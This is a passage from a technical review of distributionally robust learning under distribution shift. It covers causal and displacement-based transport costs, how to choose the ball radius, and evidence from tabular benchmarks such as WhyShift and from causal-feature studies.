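*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026), an anonymous conference submission, uses several sources differently and can work with random subsamples. It fits a separate model of the label given the features to each source, and its adversary chooses the worst mixture of these models. A Wasserstein ball, with an isotropic cost on a network's features, covers only shifts in the inputs. The learner therefore becomes robust to changes in the relation between features and label without needing a separate transport cost for each feature. On Waterbirds, the method used three of the four groups as labelled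 training data and 56 unlabelled images from the remaining group as the target. Accuracy on that group was 87.3%, compared with 48.4% for ERM. However, the target group contains only one kind of bird, so this accuracy does not show whether the model now misclassifies the other kind as that one. On coloured digits, accuracy rose only from 0.9% to 7.5%. The method also requires unlabelled examples from the new population, and the experiments used a small labelled set from it to choose the radii.

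### Prices from observed displacements

If some individuals have been recorded both before and after a shift, a practitioner can see directly which features moved. Naumann, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Modeling of Distribution Shifts via Displacement-Reshaped Optimal Transport*, turn such records into a transport cost. Let D be the average of ddᵀ over the observed displacements d. Their cost is

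(x − x')ᵀ (I + sD)⁻¹ (x − x'),

where s sets how strongly the observations count. A direction in which nothing moved keeps the price 1, and a direction in which the average squared displacement is m gets the price 1/(1 + sm). SAL starts from equal prices and raises some of them, whereas this method lowers some, so at the same radius its ball contains the isotropic one.

Naumann and colleagues use the cost to match samples from before and after a shift, not to train a robust model. For linear regression, though, the dual penalty would follow from the earlier formula:

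√δ · √(‖β‖² + s · average of (βᵀd)²).

The second term penalises a model whose predictions change between an individual's two records. Apart from the ‖β‖² term, this resembles the penalty from same-object pairs in the previous section.

Suppose we observe individuals in the running example before and after α changes from 1 to −1, with S, Y and η unchanged. V moves by −2Y, with a mean square of 8, and S does not move. Naumann and colleagues suggest dividing the strength s by the sum of the diagonal entries of D, and use a strength of 100 for two of their datasets. With that strength, the transport cost gives V a weight of 1/101 and S a weight of 1. At a radius of about 0.01, this gives nearly the same predictor as the earlier weights of 100 and 1, about 0.81S + 0.14V.

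The main test is to predict where each point moved, given the full samples from before and after the shift. The method also receives five correctly matched pairs for the sensor data, and 40 for two interlocking half-moons of points that rotate. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and true destinations. Shuffled pairs contain the same points, matched at random. The kernel version measures displacements after a nonlinear transformation of the features.

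| Data | Shift | Euclidean cost | Observed pairs | Shuffled pairs | Observed pairs, kernel version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality | 1 hour | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Air quality | 6 hours | 1.36 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| Appliance energy | 1 hour | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Appliance energy | 6 hours | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.98 | 1.27 |
| Half-moons | 90° rotation | 1.33 | 1.06 | 1.37 | 0.10 |

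The correct pairs reduced the error much more than the shuffled ones, so the information came mainly from the matching. For appliance energy at six hours, one pair reduced the kernel version's error from 1.84 to 1.72, and 20 pairs reduced it to 0.63. Defining the transport cost with a single matrix was not enough for the rotation, because points in different places move in different directions. The kernel version handled this well, but Naumann and colleagues took its settings from the best results of a search and note that it requires precise tuning.

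The kernel version was also applied to the autumn migration of North American birds. Using 47 weekly displacements from four tracked birds, it matched 2,266 untracked positions mostly along north–south routes, while the Euclidean cost produced many implausible east–west flights.

Naumann and colleagues warn that unrepresentative displacements can mislead the method. Displacements pose another problem for robust training because they show which features moved, not which can move without changing the target. If a patient's disease worsens between two visits, its causes may change along with the diagnosis. The method would then assign those causes a low transport cost, and an adversary that keeps labels fixed would shift them and create mislabeled examples. Using only pairs with the same target value would remove many of these cases, but it requires labels from after the shift.

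## Costs computed through a structural causal model

A transport cost with a separate weight for each feature assumes that the features can change independently. If one feature causes another, the adversary can then create data points that could never occur. For example, if age has a low weight and years of schooling a high one, the adversary can turn a 40-year-old with 17 years of schooling into a 12-year-old with 17 years of schooling. A matrix Λ with off-diagonal entries can make the cost depend on joint changes instead, and a causal model of the features provides a way to find those entries.

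### Noise variables and counterfactuals

A structural causal model (SCM) has one equation for each variable, which computes it from its direct causes and a noise variable. In the additive version,

Vⱼ = fⱼ(direct causes of Vⱼ) + Uⱼ.

The noise Uⱼ stands for everything else that influences Vⱼ. The model allows no causal loops and usually assumes that the noise variables are independent, which rules out hidden common causes. One can solve the equations for a person's noise values from their features. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps those noise values, changes one variable and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

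*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* gives an example with gender G (1 for men, 0 for women), education E and income I, on arbitrary scales:

E = G + U_E,  I = G + 2E + U_I.

A man with E = 1 and I = 1 has noise U_E = 0 and U_I = −2. If he had been a woman with the same noise, he would have had E = 0 and I = −2. Changing only the gender column instead gives a woman with E = 1 and I = 1, whose noise is U_E = 1 and U_I = −1. If noise is interpreted as talent, as the paper does, this woman is more talented than the man, and his true counterpart is the woman with the same noise.

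### Prices on the noise

The paper's method, causally fair DRO (CDRO), sets the transport cost on the noise variables. With a squared distance, the cost is

c = Σⱼ (Uⱼ − U'ⱼ)² + ∞ · 1{y ≠ y'},

where the sum leaves out the sensitive attributes. Changing the man's gender and carrying the change through to education and income costs nothing. Turning him into the more talented woman costs 1 + 1 = 2. The paper also proves that this form is hard to avoid. If a distance is zero between all such counterparts and satisfies the triangle inequality, it can depend only on the noise of the non-sensitive features.

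If a sensitive attribute has causes of its own, CDRO cuts those links and lets the attribute take any value. In the running example, V has no effects on other features, so treating it as the sensitive attribute sets the transport cost of changing V to zero and leaves the cost of changing S as it was. SenSR would use the same cost. The causal model changes the cost only when the suspect feature influences other features.

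Duality again replaces the search over distributions with a search for each example:

sup_{Q ∈ B_δ(P̂)} E_Q[ℓ] = min_{γ ≥ 0} { γδ + (1/N) Σᵢ sup_a sup_Δ [ℓ(vᵢ(a, Δ), yᵢ) − γ‖Δ‖²] }.

Here vᵢ(a, Δ) denotes the features of example i after the adversary sets the sensitive attribute to a, adds Δ to the other noise variables and recomputes everything downstream. The paper presents this as a new theorem because earlier proofs required a positive cost between different points. However, the proof by Zhang and colleagues allows any transport cost, so it appears to cover this result already.

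### From β to Mᵀβ

For linear equations, the penalty has a simple form. Let A be a sensitive attribute and let X = mA + U be a feature that it affects. The matrix M that turns the noise (A, U) into the features (A, X) has rows (1, 0) and (m, 1). A linear predictor can be rewritten in terms of the noise:

β_A A + β_X X = (β_A + mβ_X)A + β_X U.

The new coefficients are Mᵀβ = (β_A + mβ_X, β_X). If λ_A and λ_U are the prices of changing A and U, the earlier formula for squared error applies to these coefficients, and the penalty is

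√δ · √((β_A + mβ_X)²/λ_A + β_X²/λ_U).

The first term contains the total effect of A on the prediction, both direct and through X. A separate weight on each feature would penalise only the direct effect, β_A. In general, if the diagonal matrix D holds the weights on the noise terms, the causal cost is a Mahalanobis cost with Λ = (M⁻¹)ᵀDM⁻¹. With nonlinear equations, the cost of a given change would depend on where it starts.

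As λ_A approaches zero, the learner has to set β_A = −mβ_X, so the prediction becomes β_X(X − mA) = β_X U, and the model uses A to remove A's influence from X. Suppose A is −1 or 1 with equal probability, m = 1 and Y = X + ε, where U and ε are standard normal. ERM predicts X, with an error of 1. Its coefficient on A is already zero, so deleting the A column doesn't change the predictions, but changing A from −1 to 1 still raises the prediction by 2. With A free to shift and a radius near zero, the robust model predicts X − A. Changing A no longer affects the prediction, but the error rises to 2 because A influences Y.

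Real attributes have a limited range, and the paper's formula for this case is

(√R_cf + √δ · ‖(Mᵀβ)_X‖)².

R_cf is the largest squared error across all values of the attribute A, averaged over the training examples, and (Mᵀβ)_X leaves out A's own entry. By the earlier argument for zero transport costs, the best linear model with an intercept still gives A a total effect of zero. Computing U for each person and applying an isotropic cost to those values could produce the same model.

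For nonlinear models and equations, the paper gives a small-radius approximation that uses gradients with respect to the noise, so each feature's gradient includes its effects through other features. The published formula takes the largest gradient over all values of the attribute. This can overstate the worst case, because at a small radius the adversary chooses the value with the highest loss, and only the gradient at that value affects the result.

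### A counterfactual that stops at the label

Carrying changes through the features can also increase reliance on a shortcut. In the running example, the equations for the features alone are S = U_S and V = S + U_V, with U_V = ε + η. Equal prices on U_S and U_V give the penalty

√δ · √((β_S + β_V)² + β_V²).

The solution satisfies β_V/β_S = 1 + k, where k grows from zero as the radius δ increases. At δ = 13/29, the radius in the earlier table, the coefficients are 0.17 on S and 0.33 on V. With equal transport costs on the features, they were 0.29 and 0.43, so the ratio rises from 1.5 to 2. As δ approaches 1, both coefficients approach zero and the ratio grows without limit, so almost all of the remaining weight is on V.

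The fixed-label problem recurs here because a change in S now changes V but not Y, which lies between them in the causal graph. Assigning infinite transport cost to changes in U_S avoids this, and the penalty is then √δ · |β_V|, as with the restricted cost.

### Estimated equations and missing arrows

Practitioners rarely know the equations, so CDRO also comes with a guarantee for estimated ones. Let d be the distance computed from the true equations and d̂ the estimate, and suppose that they differ by at most M_d N^(−η) for every pair of points. With high probability, the worst-case loss of the trained model then exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by at most a sampling term that shrinks like N^(−1/2) plus a term proportional to

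M_d · N^(−η) / δ^(p−1).

In this bound, δ limits the distance itself, p is the power in the transport cost, and η is a rate, not the noise in the running example. If η = ¼, halving the second term takes 16 times as much data. Unlike the bound of Yurochkin and colleagues, this bound allows free movement without requiring every model to ignore the free attribute, because it limits only how fast the loss changes with the other noise variables.

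The guarantee assumes that the error in the distance disappears as the sample grows, but more data will not correct a wrong graph. In the example with A and X, if the analyst uses m = 0.8 instead of 1, the robust model at a radius near zero predicts about 1.15(X − 0.8A), and changing A from −1 to 1 still moves the prediction by 0.46. If the analyst omits the arrow from A to X or reverses it, the method deletes A and the full difference of 2 remains. A hidden common cause of A and X can make the estimated m too large, so that the model overcorrects.

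### Tests on income and reoffending data

The paper tests CDRO with logistic regression on the census income data, on COMPAS, a set of criminal justice records, and on synthetic data with known equations:

X₁ = 2A + U₁,  X₂ = A − X₁ + U₂.

The log-odds of a positive label are X₁ + X₂, which equals A + U₂, so a score can depend on A even if it omits the column A. The total effect of A is zero only if β_A + 2β₁ − β₂ = 0. The coefficients (β_A, β₁, β₂) = (−1, 1, 1) satisfy this condition, but the true ones, (0, 1, 1), do not.

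The main measure is the unfair area, the share of people for whom someone within a distance Δ gets a different classification. Over 100 random seeds, CDRO had a smaller unfair area than ERM, ordinary adversarial training and a method designed to help people reverse unfavourable decisions. This held on all three datasets at both Δ = 0.05 and Δ = 0.01. CDRO was slightly less accurate than ERM.

The unfair area uses the same kind of causal distance as CDRO's training objective, so a good result partly reflects that overlap. The unfair area also depends on the causal graph. In the graph for the income data, age affects education and working hours but not marital status, so the adversary can still make a married person much younger without changing their marital status. The paper measures accuracy, fairness and robustness to small perturbations, but not accuracy after a distribution shift.

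### Keeping the noise independent

CDRO changes the price of a move but still lets the adversary change several noise variables in a coordinated way. Include Y in the running example as a variable with its own equation:

S = U_S,  Y = S + U_Y,  V = Y + U_V.

Reversing the sign of α subtracts 2Y from V, which is the same as adding −2(U_S + U_Y) to U_V. The noise in V then depends on the other noise variables, so the new distribution no longer fits the original equations with independent noise.

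*Designing Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization Using Structural Causal Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) restricts the ball to distributions that obey the original structural equations. The noise variables must be independent both before and after transport, and a transport plan must move each one without reference to the others. The noise may still change in mean, spread or shape.

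This removes the reversal of α from the ball at every radius. But the ball can contain a shift in which S rises by 1 and both Y and V follow, which a ball with fixed labels excludes. The transport cost of this shift is 1 if U_S has unit weight. In Liu and colleagues' simulations, the new ball allows the kind of change seen in the growing noise in V, but not the changes in α.

With equal prices on all three noise variables, robust training over this ball returns the ERM predictor, 0.5S + 0.5V, at every radius. The noise in Y and the noise in V affect the error symmetrically, so the learner does best to balance them. If only the noise in V can change, and has unit price, the coefficient on V is

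β_V = 1 / (1 + (1 + √δ)²).

It falls from 0.5 at δ = 0 to 0.2 at δ = 1 but never reaches zero. Under the restricted cost, it reached zero at δ = 1 because the adversary there could also make the change in V depend on S and Y.

Ehyaei and colleagues compare their constraint with a looser one, 𝒢-causal transport, which preserves the causal graph but not the equations. They consider their smaller ball more realistic because preserving only the graph allows a weak causal link to become a strong one. But for spurious features, such changes may be the main concern. The graph S → Y → V is the same whether α is 1 or −1, so a 𝒢-causal ball with fixed labels still contains the reversal, at the usual cost of 8λ_V. A practitioner who expects the link to change should therefore preserve the graph but not the equation for V.

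### Computing the structural distance

Ehyaei and colleagues assume that the transport cost is a sum of costs, one for each noise variable. Under that assumption, the constraint on plans doesn't change the distance between two distributions that both obey the equations. An optimal unconstrained plan can already move each noise variable separately, and its total cost is the sum of the separate transport costs. The ball is smaller only because it excludes distributions that violate the equations. The constraint on plans would matter for a cost that doesn't split up this way, such as the ordinary distance between the features.

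They also propose a relaxed version that allows any plan π but adds a penalty for dependence:

E_π[c] + ω · KL(π ‖ π_⊗).

The plan π_⊗ moves each noise variable as π does, but independently of the others. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two plans are the same. The relaxed distance approaches the structural one as ω grows, and the ordinary transport distance as ω approaches zero. With a finite ω, the reversal of α is possible again, but the penalty adds at least 1.10ω to its cost, because the noise in V becomes dependent on the rest.

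The algorithm estimates the equations and converts the data to noise values. It then alternates between replacing part of the penalty with a linear approximation and solving the simpler problem with the Sinkhorn algorithm, a standard method for approximate transport. The computation covers every combination of noise values before and after the move, so three noise variables with 100 values each on both sides give 10¹² combinations.

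### Sample size and a small simulation

Independent noise variables reduce the data needed for a ball of a given radius to contain the true distribution. In general, the required radius shrinks like N^(−1/d) for N samples and d features, if d is large. Ehyaei and colleagues estimate each noise variable's distribution separately, combine the estimates assuming independence, and convert the result back to features. If each noise variable is a single number, the radius then shrinks like N^(−1/(2p)), regardless of the number of features. With d = 10 and p = 1, halving the radius takes 4 times as much data instead of about 1,000 times.

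This rate assumes the equations are known. For estimated equations, the paper's theorem labelled a finite-sample guarantee shows only that the relaxed distance is close to the correct one when the estimated equations are close enough to the true ones. It doesn't give the number of examples needed to estimate them that closely.

The simulation uses two variables, age A and education E = αA + U_E, with α between −1 and 1. For each type of ball, Ehyaei and colleagues generated 10,000 distributions and recorded the highest average value of each of several test functions. For the squared difference between age and education, the worst case over the 𝒢-causal ball was 5.5% higher than over the structural ball at a radius of 0.1 and 29.6% higher at a radius of 0.4. For the absolute value of their sum, the gap was only 0.7% to 1.1%. The theory already implies that the structural ball has the lower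 worst case, so the simulation mainly shows how much lower it can be. Because the distributions were sampled at random, the recorded maximums may be lower than the true ones.

Ehyaei and colleagues did not train a predictor in the simulation. They do not yet have a strong duality theorem for the new ball, and they describe such a theorem as essential for practical problems.

### Another meaning of "causal" transport

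In operations research and the study of time series, "causal transport" usually refers to the order in which information becomes available, not to an SCM. Ehyaei and colleagues describe a version called adapted transport, in which the new value of the i-th variable may depend on the original values of the first i variables but not on those of later ones. For example, if a shop sees a weather forecast before it learns the day's demand, the adversary may alter the forecast, but not in a way that depends on the demand. This requires only a known order of the variables, with no graph or equations.

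The order in which variables become available can change the distance between two distributions. In the running example, suppose that S and V are available before Y, and that moving S or Y has infinite cost. The plan that subtracts 2Y from V is no longer allowed, because Y is not yet available. Replacing V with −V produces the same reversed distribution without using Y. The average squared move is then 4 times the variance of V, which raises the transport cost from 8λ_V to 12λ_V, and no permitted plan has a lower cost. If V becomes available after Y, as its causal role suggests, the original plan is allowed and the cost remains 8λ_V.

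## Choosing the radius and testing the cost against real shifts

In the running example, with an infinite transport cost on S and a unit cost on V, the model drops V at a radius of 1, but the ball needs a radius of 8 to contain the reversal of α. Calculating these radii requires knowing how the data are generated. Practitioners rarely know this, so they have to choose the radius another way.

### Rules that guard against sampling error

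Statistical rules for the radius usually assume that no shift will happen. *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning* treats the ball as a set of plausible variations of the training sample, each with its own best-fitting coefficients. The relevant ball is the smallest one containing a distribution for which the true coefficients fit best. Its radius varies from sample to sample, so the rule sets δ to a high quantile of that radius, such as the 95th percentile.

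With a squared cost, this radius shrinks like 1/N. At the true coefficients, the average product of residual and features is zero in the population but typically of order 1/√N in a sample. The adversary can cancel it by moving the examples distances of order 1/√N, which the cost then squares. In the running example, with an infinite weight on S and a unit weight on V, the 95% rule gives a radius of about 9/N. Chen and Paschalidis also describe a rule for the unsquared distance that sets the radius proportional to √(log(1/t)/N), where t is the accepted probability of failure.

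A radius that shrinks like this gives little protection against a lasting shift. With 100 examples, the radius is about 0.09, and the earlier formula for the coefficients gives a weight of 0.39 on V and an error of 2.7 after the reversal. With 10,000 examples, the radius is about 0.0009, the weight is 0.49 and the error is 3.4. A practitioner who follows the rule and collects more data of the same kind therefore gets a model that is more exposed to the reversal.

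### Why ordinary validation selects a radius of zero

Practitioners often try several radii and keep the one with the lowest error on held-out data. If the held-out data come from the training distribution, this fails for a simple reason. In the running example, the robust predictor's error at α = 1 is

1/(2 − δ) for δ ≤ 1,

which is lowest at δ = 0. In a small sample, validation may select a positive radius because some shrinkage reduces overfitting, but that radius has nothing to do with how far α might move.

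The result changes when the validation data come from a second environment. The table shows the radius with the lowest error for different values of α in the validation data, when all the training data have α = 1.

| α in validation data | Radius that contains this shift | Radius selected | Weight on V | Error after reversal (α = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 3.20 |
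| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.13 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1 or more | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The selected radius is smaller than the one needed to cover the shift, because a ball that large also contains worse shifts that are absent from the validation data. If the held-out environment is only mildly different, validation gives little protection against a reversal.

Without a second environment, one could hold out unusual training examples for validation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) adds a Wasserstein ball inside each group of group DRO. It orders the training data with t-SNE, which maps similar examples close together, and validates on the extremes. This can reveal sensitivity to rare feature values. But choosing examples by their features leaves E[Y | S, V] unchanged, so in the running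 example the ERM predictor would still perform best and the selected radius would still be zero.

The same weakness appears in real data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, built a benchmark called WhyShift from US census, traffic accident and taxi data. They trained 22 methods, each with 200 settings, on one population and tested them on another. For income prediction, accuracy in California, where the models were trained, explained only 19% of the variation in accuracy in Puerto Rico. For accident severity, accuracy in California explained 4% of the variation in accuracy in Oregon.

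Three criteria for choosing settings for the Puerto Rico test, including accuracy on the worst subgroup, used only Californian data and gave similar results. Choosing the settings on data from Puerto Rico instead substantially improved both the DRO methods and the tree ensembles, which combine many decision trees.

### Stating the size of the shift

Another option is to state a plausible shift and convert it into a radius. A practitioner who thinks α might fall to 0.5 would train at a radius of 0.5. If α does fall that far, the error is 0.86, as in the earlier comparison with deleting V, while the radius selected by validation on that environment gives 0.83. The stated radius therefore adds only 0.03 to the error here, and it gives more protection if α falls further.

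*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) describes the trade-off with a bound that has two terms. One is

L · inf_{P ∈ B_r} d_W(P_T, P),

where L is a constant, r is the radius, P_T is the future distribution and d_W is the Wasserstein distance. The infimum is the distance from the future distribution to the nearest point of the ball. The other term is a regularisation penalty. If the future distribution lies an unsquared distance d from the training data, the first term is L(d − r) up to r = d and zero from there on. Enlarging the ball beyond d therefore brings no further gain from the first term. Setting r this way requires at least a rough value for d, and the paper acknowledges that a decision-maker may not have one.

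The value of d also depends on the cost. Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, argue that distances in high-dimensional feature spaces lead to very large balls and poor performance. Suppose the running example had 100 further features, each with a cost weight of 1. A radius of 8, needed to contain the reversal of α, would also let the adversary shift each of those features by 0.28 in every example. With an infinite cost weight on everything except V, the same radius allows only changes in V.

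### Which shifts occur in tabular data

A well-chosen radius does not help if the future distribution is outside the ball at every radius. Whether that happens depends on what changes in practice. WhyShift uses the method of *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) to separate performance losses caused by changes in the features X from those caused by changes in the relation between X and the target.

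Let p and q be the densities of the features in the training and future populations, and let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average loss at feature value x in each. The method constructs a common distribution of features with density proportional to pq/(p + q), which gives weight only to values that occur in both populations. The increase in loss is then the sum of three differences:

- E_common[R_P] − E_P[R_P], from moving the training features to the common distribution;
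- E_common[R_Q] − E_common[R_P], from the changed relation at the same feature values;
- E_Q[R_Q] − E_common[R_Q], from moving the common features to the future distribution.

The middle difference is the part due to a shift in Y given X. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of them, this part accounted for over half of the fall. (In their introduction, they put the share of pairs in which it was the primary cause at 80%.) Shifts in the features alone dominated only when the researchers compared different years or built an artificial shift by age.

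Costs with fixed labels can represent some changes in Y given X, because moving V while holding Y fixed, as in the reversal of α, changes that relation. However, Liu and colleagues conjecture that most of the changes in the benchmark arise because important variables are missing from the tables, such as economic conditions that differ between places. If so, the relation between the target and the apparently stable features can change too, and an infinite cost on moving S and Y excludes that change from the ball.

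A case study by Liu and colleagues supports this reading. An income model trained in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and 89% of the drop came from a change in the relation between the features and income. That relation differed most among college-educated people in business, legal and educational jobs. The researchers suspected that language mattered, so they added English proficiency from the census records. Accuracy rose to 81.8% in California and 79.7% in Puerto Rico. The added feature made no significant difference in South Dakota, so it does not help with every shift.

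No choice of transport costs on the original columns could have supplied this information. Adding data from Puerto Rico also improved accuracy, and 250 examples from the affected part of the population helped more than 250 random ones.

Another difficulty is that an infinite transport cost for changing labels excludes changes in label frequency from the ball. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found that such changes are strongly related to the size of the drop in models' accuracy in a new domain.

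### How robust methods performed

The robust methods in WhyShift had no consistent advantage, doing well in three of the seven main settings and worse in the others. Their results also varied a lot with their hyperparameters. Tree ensembles were competitive in six of the seven settings, but their accuracy fell about as much as other models' did from the training population to the target population. They may have been competitive only because they fitted the training population better.

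The experiment provides limited evidence about weighted transport costs for two reasons. Its DRO methods either used balls that reweight training examples or were forms of group DRO, so none could change V for an individual example. They also used neural networks as their base model, while several competing methods used XGBoost, a tree ensemble that tends to do better on tabular data. The 2025 revision, now called *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, covers 172 pairs of populations and 45 methods. According to its abstract, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the type of model and its tuning mattered more than the choice of ball or radius.

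A comparison between a weighted cost and ERM should use the same base model and put the same effort into tuning both, or the result will partly reflect differences in model and tuning.

### Predictors restricted to causal features

A common suggestion is to assign a high transport cost to shifts in the target's causes and a low cost to shifts in all other features. As the radius grows, this amounts to training on the causes alone. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested that limit on 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They selected features that almost certainly influence the target, and a broader set of arguably causal ones, then compared models trained on each set with models trained on all features.

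Models with all the features were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, up to error bars, in both the original and new domains. Their accuracy fell significantly less than the causal models' in seven tasks. The causal models' accuracy fell less in only one task, predicting death in hospital, where they always predicted the majority label.

The strictly causal sets were small, which partly explains these results. For length of stay in intensive care, Nastl and Hardt classified 5 of 7,491 features as causal, and in seven tasks the causal models did little more than predict the majority label. The broader sets are a fairer test, but models trained on them still did no better than models trained on all the features. In 15 of the 16 tasks, they lost about as much accuracy between domains.

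The results for effects of the target are closer to the running example. Diabetes, for instance, raises the risk of hypertension and high cholesterol, so those features play the role of V. In all five tasks with such features, adding them to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain, although models that used only the effects sometimes did extremely badly there. This is the pattern to expect if α moves a little but does not vanish or reverse. Combining a large radius with a low transport cost for these features would have discarded useful information.

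In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM and four other causal methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. The few subsets that beat the full set were all in a task about whether students answer questions correctly, and all lacked the column for the skill being tested. That skill clearly affects the answer, so the one feature worth removing was a cause, and a rule based on causation alone would have given it a high transport cost.

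Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these datasets do not satisfy the assumptions of the causal theory. They re-examined the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many features labelled causal, such as place of birth and race in the income data, changed most in their relation to the target, while many labelled non-causal hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels are wrong or that there are hidden confounders. Nastl and Hardt had also said that their results cast doubt on whether the theory's assumptions hold for ordinary tabular data, not on the theory itself.

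To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulate

y = ax + s·bᵀr + noise,

with s = 1 in training. They call x causal and r non-causal. As in the running example, using all the features is better when s stays at 1 and worse when it becomes −1. If the features are independent with unit variance, the full model has an excess error of (1 − s)²‖b‖² and the restricted model one of s²‖b‖², so the full model is better whenever s stays above 0.5. The equation as written makes r a cause of y as well, so the simulation is really about unstable features rather than non-causal ones.

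That distinction matters more for the choice of prices than the disagreement does. Both papers describe data in which some causes are unstable and some effects are stable. In such cases, prices should follow the evidence about stability. Nastl and Hardt point to medical tasks where causal methods may still help, such as predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Such a change can alter what a column means without altering the patients, which is close to the kind of shift that a low price on V describes.

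### Measuring a model's sensitivity feature by feature

The cost can also be used to test a model after training. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) invert the robust problem by fixing a loss r that would count as failure and computing the smallest transport cost at which some distribution raises the model's loss to r. A higher minimum cost means a more stable model.

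Their transport cost lets the adversary move an example's features or change the example's weight in the population, and it penalizes the two changes separately. To test feature j alone, they put an infinite penalty on changing any other feature or the label.

For linear regression, if the adversary cannot reweight examples, the earlier formula for the worst case gives the answer directly:

δⱼ = λⱼ (√r − √M)² / βⱼ²,

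where M is the model's current mean squared error. Take r = 2 in the running example, the error of always predicting zero, with unit prices on S and V. The table compares ERM with the robust predictor trained at radius 0.5 under the restricted cost.

| Predictor | Cost of failure through S | Cost of failure through V |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Robust, radius 0.5 | 0.6 | 8.0 |

Robust training made the model much less sensitive to V and more sensitive to S. But the two scores are equal for ERM, even though only V is spurious. The diagnostic measures how strongly the model relies on a feature, in units set by the features' transport costs. Deciding whether that reliance is a problem requires other knowledge about the feature.

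Blanchet and colleagues applied the measure to income prediction in California, with 2,000 people for training and 2,000 for evaluation. They defined failure as an error rate of 40%. Both a logistic regression and a small neural network were notably sensitive to the column that marks a person as American Indian. The network's accuracy was 82% overall but 72% for the racial group where it was lowest.

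They then retrained with adversarial examples. One version let the adversary change all the racial columns, and another let it change only the column the diagnostic had identified. The targeted version was the most accurate on the worst-served group, ahead of the broader version and ordinary training. The same ranking held for predicting who has public health insurance.

This comparison directly tests a restricted cost against a less restricted one and ERM on real data. It supports choosing each feature's transport cost with care, but the training and test data both came from California, so it measures accuracy across groups rather than after a move to another state. Race is also encoded with a separate column for each category, so changing one column while fixing the others can produce a person with two racial categories or none. A cost that allowed the race columns to change only together,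 from one valid category to another, would describe the intended change more accurately.
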